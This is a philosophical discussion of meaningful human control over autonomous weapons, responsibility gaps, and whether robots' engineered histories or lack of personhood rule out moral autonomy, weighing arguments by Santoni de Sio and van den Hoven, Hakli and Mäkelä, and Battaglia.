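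Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that high levels of autonomy can and should go together with human control. By "autonomy" they mean operational autonomy, and their account does not settle whether a machine could govern itself in a fuller sense. For example, a human soldier meets their tracking condition if he follows lawful orders because he agrees with the reasons for them, and his officer meets their tracing condition if the officer knows what he can do and accepts responsibility for sending him. The soldier can still be autonomous. If he would refuse an order to shoot prisoners, he does not track every reason his officer might have, but he may still track the relevant ones. So on this account, human control of a machine does not entail that the machine lacks autonomy, and the account does not beg the question.

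Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, reports that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give human control three roles in the use of weapons. It should let humans step in when a weapon malfunctions, make clear who is responsible for what the weapon does, and ensure that humans make the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. Human control might fulfil the first two roles without the third. For example, a commander could accept full responsibility for a drone and be ready to recall it, but still let it select its targets.

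### Responsibility gaps

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one might arise even if nobody means any harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders know that its use is their responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what it can do. Together they have all the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but no individual has both parts of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

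The example may not show that nobody is responsible. The tracing condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" that others may blame her. The programmers could surely have worked out that people might blame them for failing to pass on what they knew. If so, they meet the condition even though they don't feel responsible. One could avoid this result by requiring, as Fischer and Ravizza did, that they actually see themselves as fair targets of blame. But then a programmer could escape responsibility by never thinking about it, and the philosopher Phil could escape it by accepting an argument about determinism.

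Someone may also be to blame for the arrangement that left the commanders so badly informed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought. Designers have a matching duty not to make this too difficult. Responsibility for a collision may trace back to the pilot's failure to check, or to the designers if he checked properly and they hid a fault. The army that sent its commanders into battle untrained seems to be in a similar position.

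Real gaps in responsibility are still possible. A learning drone might do something terrible that nobody could reasonably have expected, even after everyone had tested it carefully and used it as they should, and then nobody would be to blame. But nobody is to blame when a carefully maintained bridge collapses in an earthquake either, and we don't usually conclude that the bridge must be responsible. Gaps are troubling because people might create them deliberately, by giving machines decisions that the people themselves would otherwise have to answer for.

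### Whether a robot's history rules out autonomy

People who deny that robots can be responsible often cite a capacity robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that roboticists can reply by promising to build that capacity into future robots. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and critical reflection on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be autonomous, because of how it acquired those capacities and values.

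They rely on Mele's case of Beth, whose values the dean's brainwashers secretly replaced. Beth had a working mind that the brainwashers could bypass, and a new robot does not. But Mele extended the idea to an agent that a devil creates with attitudes it cannot shed, and to agents whom someone engineers before they have any control over their mental lives. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

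1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent does not autonomously possess an attitude that it cannot shed and that came from this kind of engineering.
3. A robot must have some attitude of this sort to do anything at all.
4. So the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in that attitude is undermined.

The third step is meant to cover robots that learn. Such a robot may behave in ways its designers could not predict, but it cannot learn without a motive. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers supply a reward function that scores the robot's results, and the robot tries to maximise its score. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as an attitude that guides everything the robot later learns.

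Cases of weakness of will, in which people seem responsible but not autonomous, are possible counterexamples to Hakli and Mäkelä's first step. The more familiar objection is that nobody chooses her genes or her upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they object only to some kinds of outside influence, and that programming is closer to brainwashing than to the way people normally acquire their characters.

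The difference in kind is hard to identify. They write that robots cannot be morally responsible because other agents gave them their characters by designing and programming them. But they later add that the source need not be an agent, so they cannot explain the difference by saying that robots have designers and children do not. The fact that other people install a robot's capacities does not explain it either. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett says that many features of consciousness are installed in people culturally, through upbringing and language.

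They could say that people can give up the values they grew up with and robots cannot. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, questions his aims, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could even imagine this story about a robot. But the son presumably still disliked pain and wanted other people's approval, and without such basic motives he might never have questioned his life. A fair comparison would match these motives with the robot's reward function, and his violent values with the aims the robot learned later. A robot might then give up a learned aim, as the son did, while keeping the reward function that led it to learn that aim.

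If a single basic motive that an agent did not choose and cannot shed is enough to undermine responsibility, then the son is not responsible either. Hakli and Mäkelä could accept this, since they leave open whether humans are responsible, but doing so would not explain the common intuition that robots differ from people. If one such motive is not enough, we need to know which attitudes a given robot can shed. Some robots might be able to reconsider nearly everything they value, and engineers might deliberately make others unable to. The argument is much more persuasive about robots that cannot reconsider their values.

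Hakli and Mäkelä say they aim to find support for the intuition about robots, and they do not claim to have settled the matter. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which presents a later version of their argument, also considers whether humans and robots could together form a morally responsible group.

### Whether only persons can have guidance control

Battaglia also starts from Fischer and Ravizza's account, but she uses it to separate people from machines. She reads guidance control as containing a demanding notion of autonomy, and argues that machines cannot properly satisfy either condition for guidance control. The first condition is reasons-responsiveness, which on her reading requires an agent to respond to the norms and practices that people share. The second is that agents own the mechanism that produces their actions. She holds that they must understand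 how it does so and accept responsibility for those actions, which requires self-reflection and a place in a moral community.

Battaglia supports this reading by drawing on two other philosophers. Stephen Darwall holds that moral obligations involve demands that people make of one another as equals. Robert Brandom holds that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and that others may ask her to justify it. According to Battaglia, artificial systems take inputs and produce outputs, but they don't recognise others as people who may make demands of them, and they don't take on commitments. She concludes that they cannot be autonomous in the sense that moral responsibility requires, no matter how sophisticated they become.

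Fischer and Ravizza's conditions do not imply this conclusion by themselves. Their account of reasons-responsiveness does not mention being human. Their ownership condition requires the agent to see herself as a fair target of other people's reactions. But this condition concerns the agent's beliefs about herself and her evidence for them, and Fischer and Ravizza do not say that only a human could have such beliefs.

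The additions from Darwall and Brandom have independent support. They help explain why we don't resent a dog for chewing a toy, and someone with no view about machines could accept them for that reason. If Battaglia begs the question, she does so when she further claims that no machine could ever meet these requirements. She supports this claim by describing what artificial systems do and fail to do, but facts about those systems don't show what every possible machine must lack. Saying that machines only turn inputs into outputs doesn't help either, since one could describe a human brain the same way.

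Battaglia could reply that a machine might appear to give and accept reasons while only simulating this. She similarly says that attempts to program machines with ethics produce "simulated morality". But we then need a way to tell simulation from the real thing. Suppose the Ruminator withdrew a claim when the farmer showed that it was false, apologised for the tractor, and afterwards avoided farms even when nobody was watching. To call this mere simulation because the Ruminator is a machine would beg the question, since the dispute is about whether a machine could do more than simulate. Dennett told Tufts Now that successful artificial colleagues would be just as autonomous as people are.

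Battaglia also says that others must in turn recognise a participant in these practices. This requirement could exclude machines for a bad reason. If being recognised means that people actually treat the agent as someone who gives reasons, a machine fails for as long as people refuse to treat it that way, whatever it can do. Slave-owners often refused to listen to the reasons of the people they enslaved. Those people may have lacked autonomy in Oshana's sense, but they could still be responsible for betraying a friend. The requirement is more plausible if it means only that others would have good grounds to recognise the agent. Whether a particular machine meets it would then depend on what that machine can do.

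Battaglia thinks the difference between people and machines supports, at least in principle, the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they are. That inference needs a moral premise as well as an account of autonomy. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom she criticises, argues that it would be unethical not to use autonomous weapons if they could reduce casualties. He could agree that such weapons aren't responsible for anything and still want armies to use them. Someone else might accept that the Ruminator is fully responsible for what it does and still think that no one should let it decide whom to kill.
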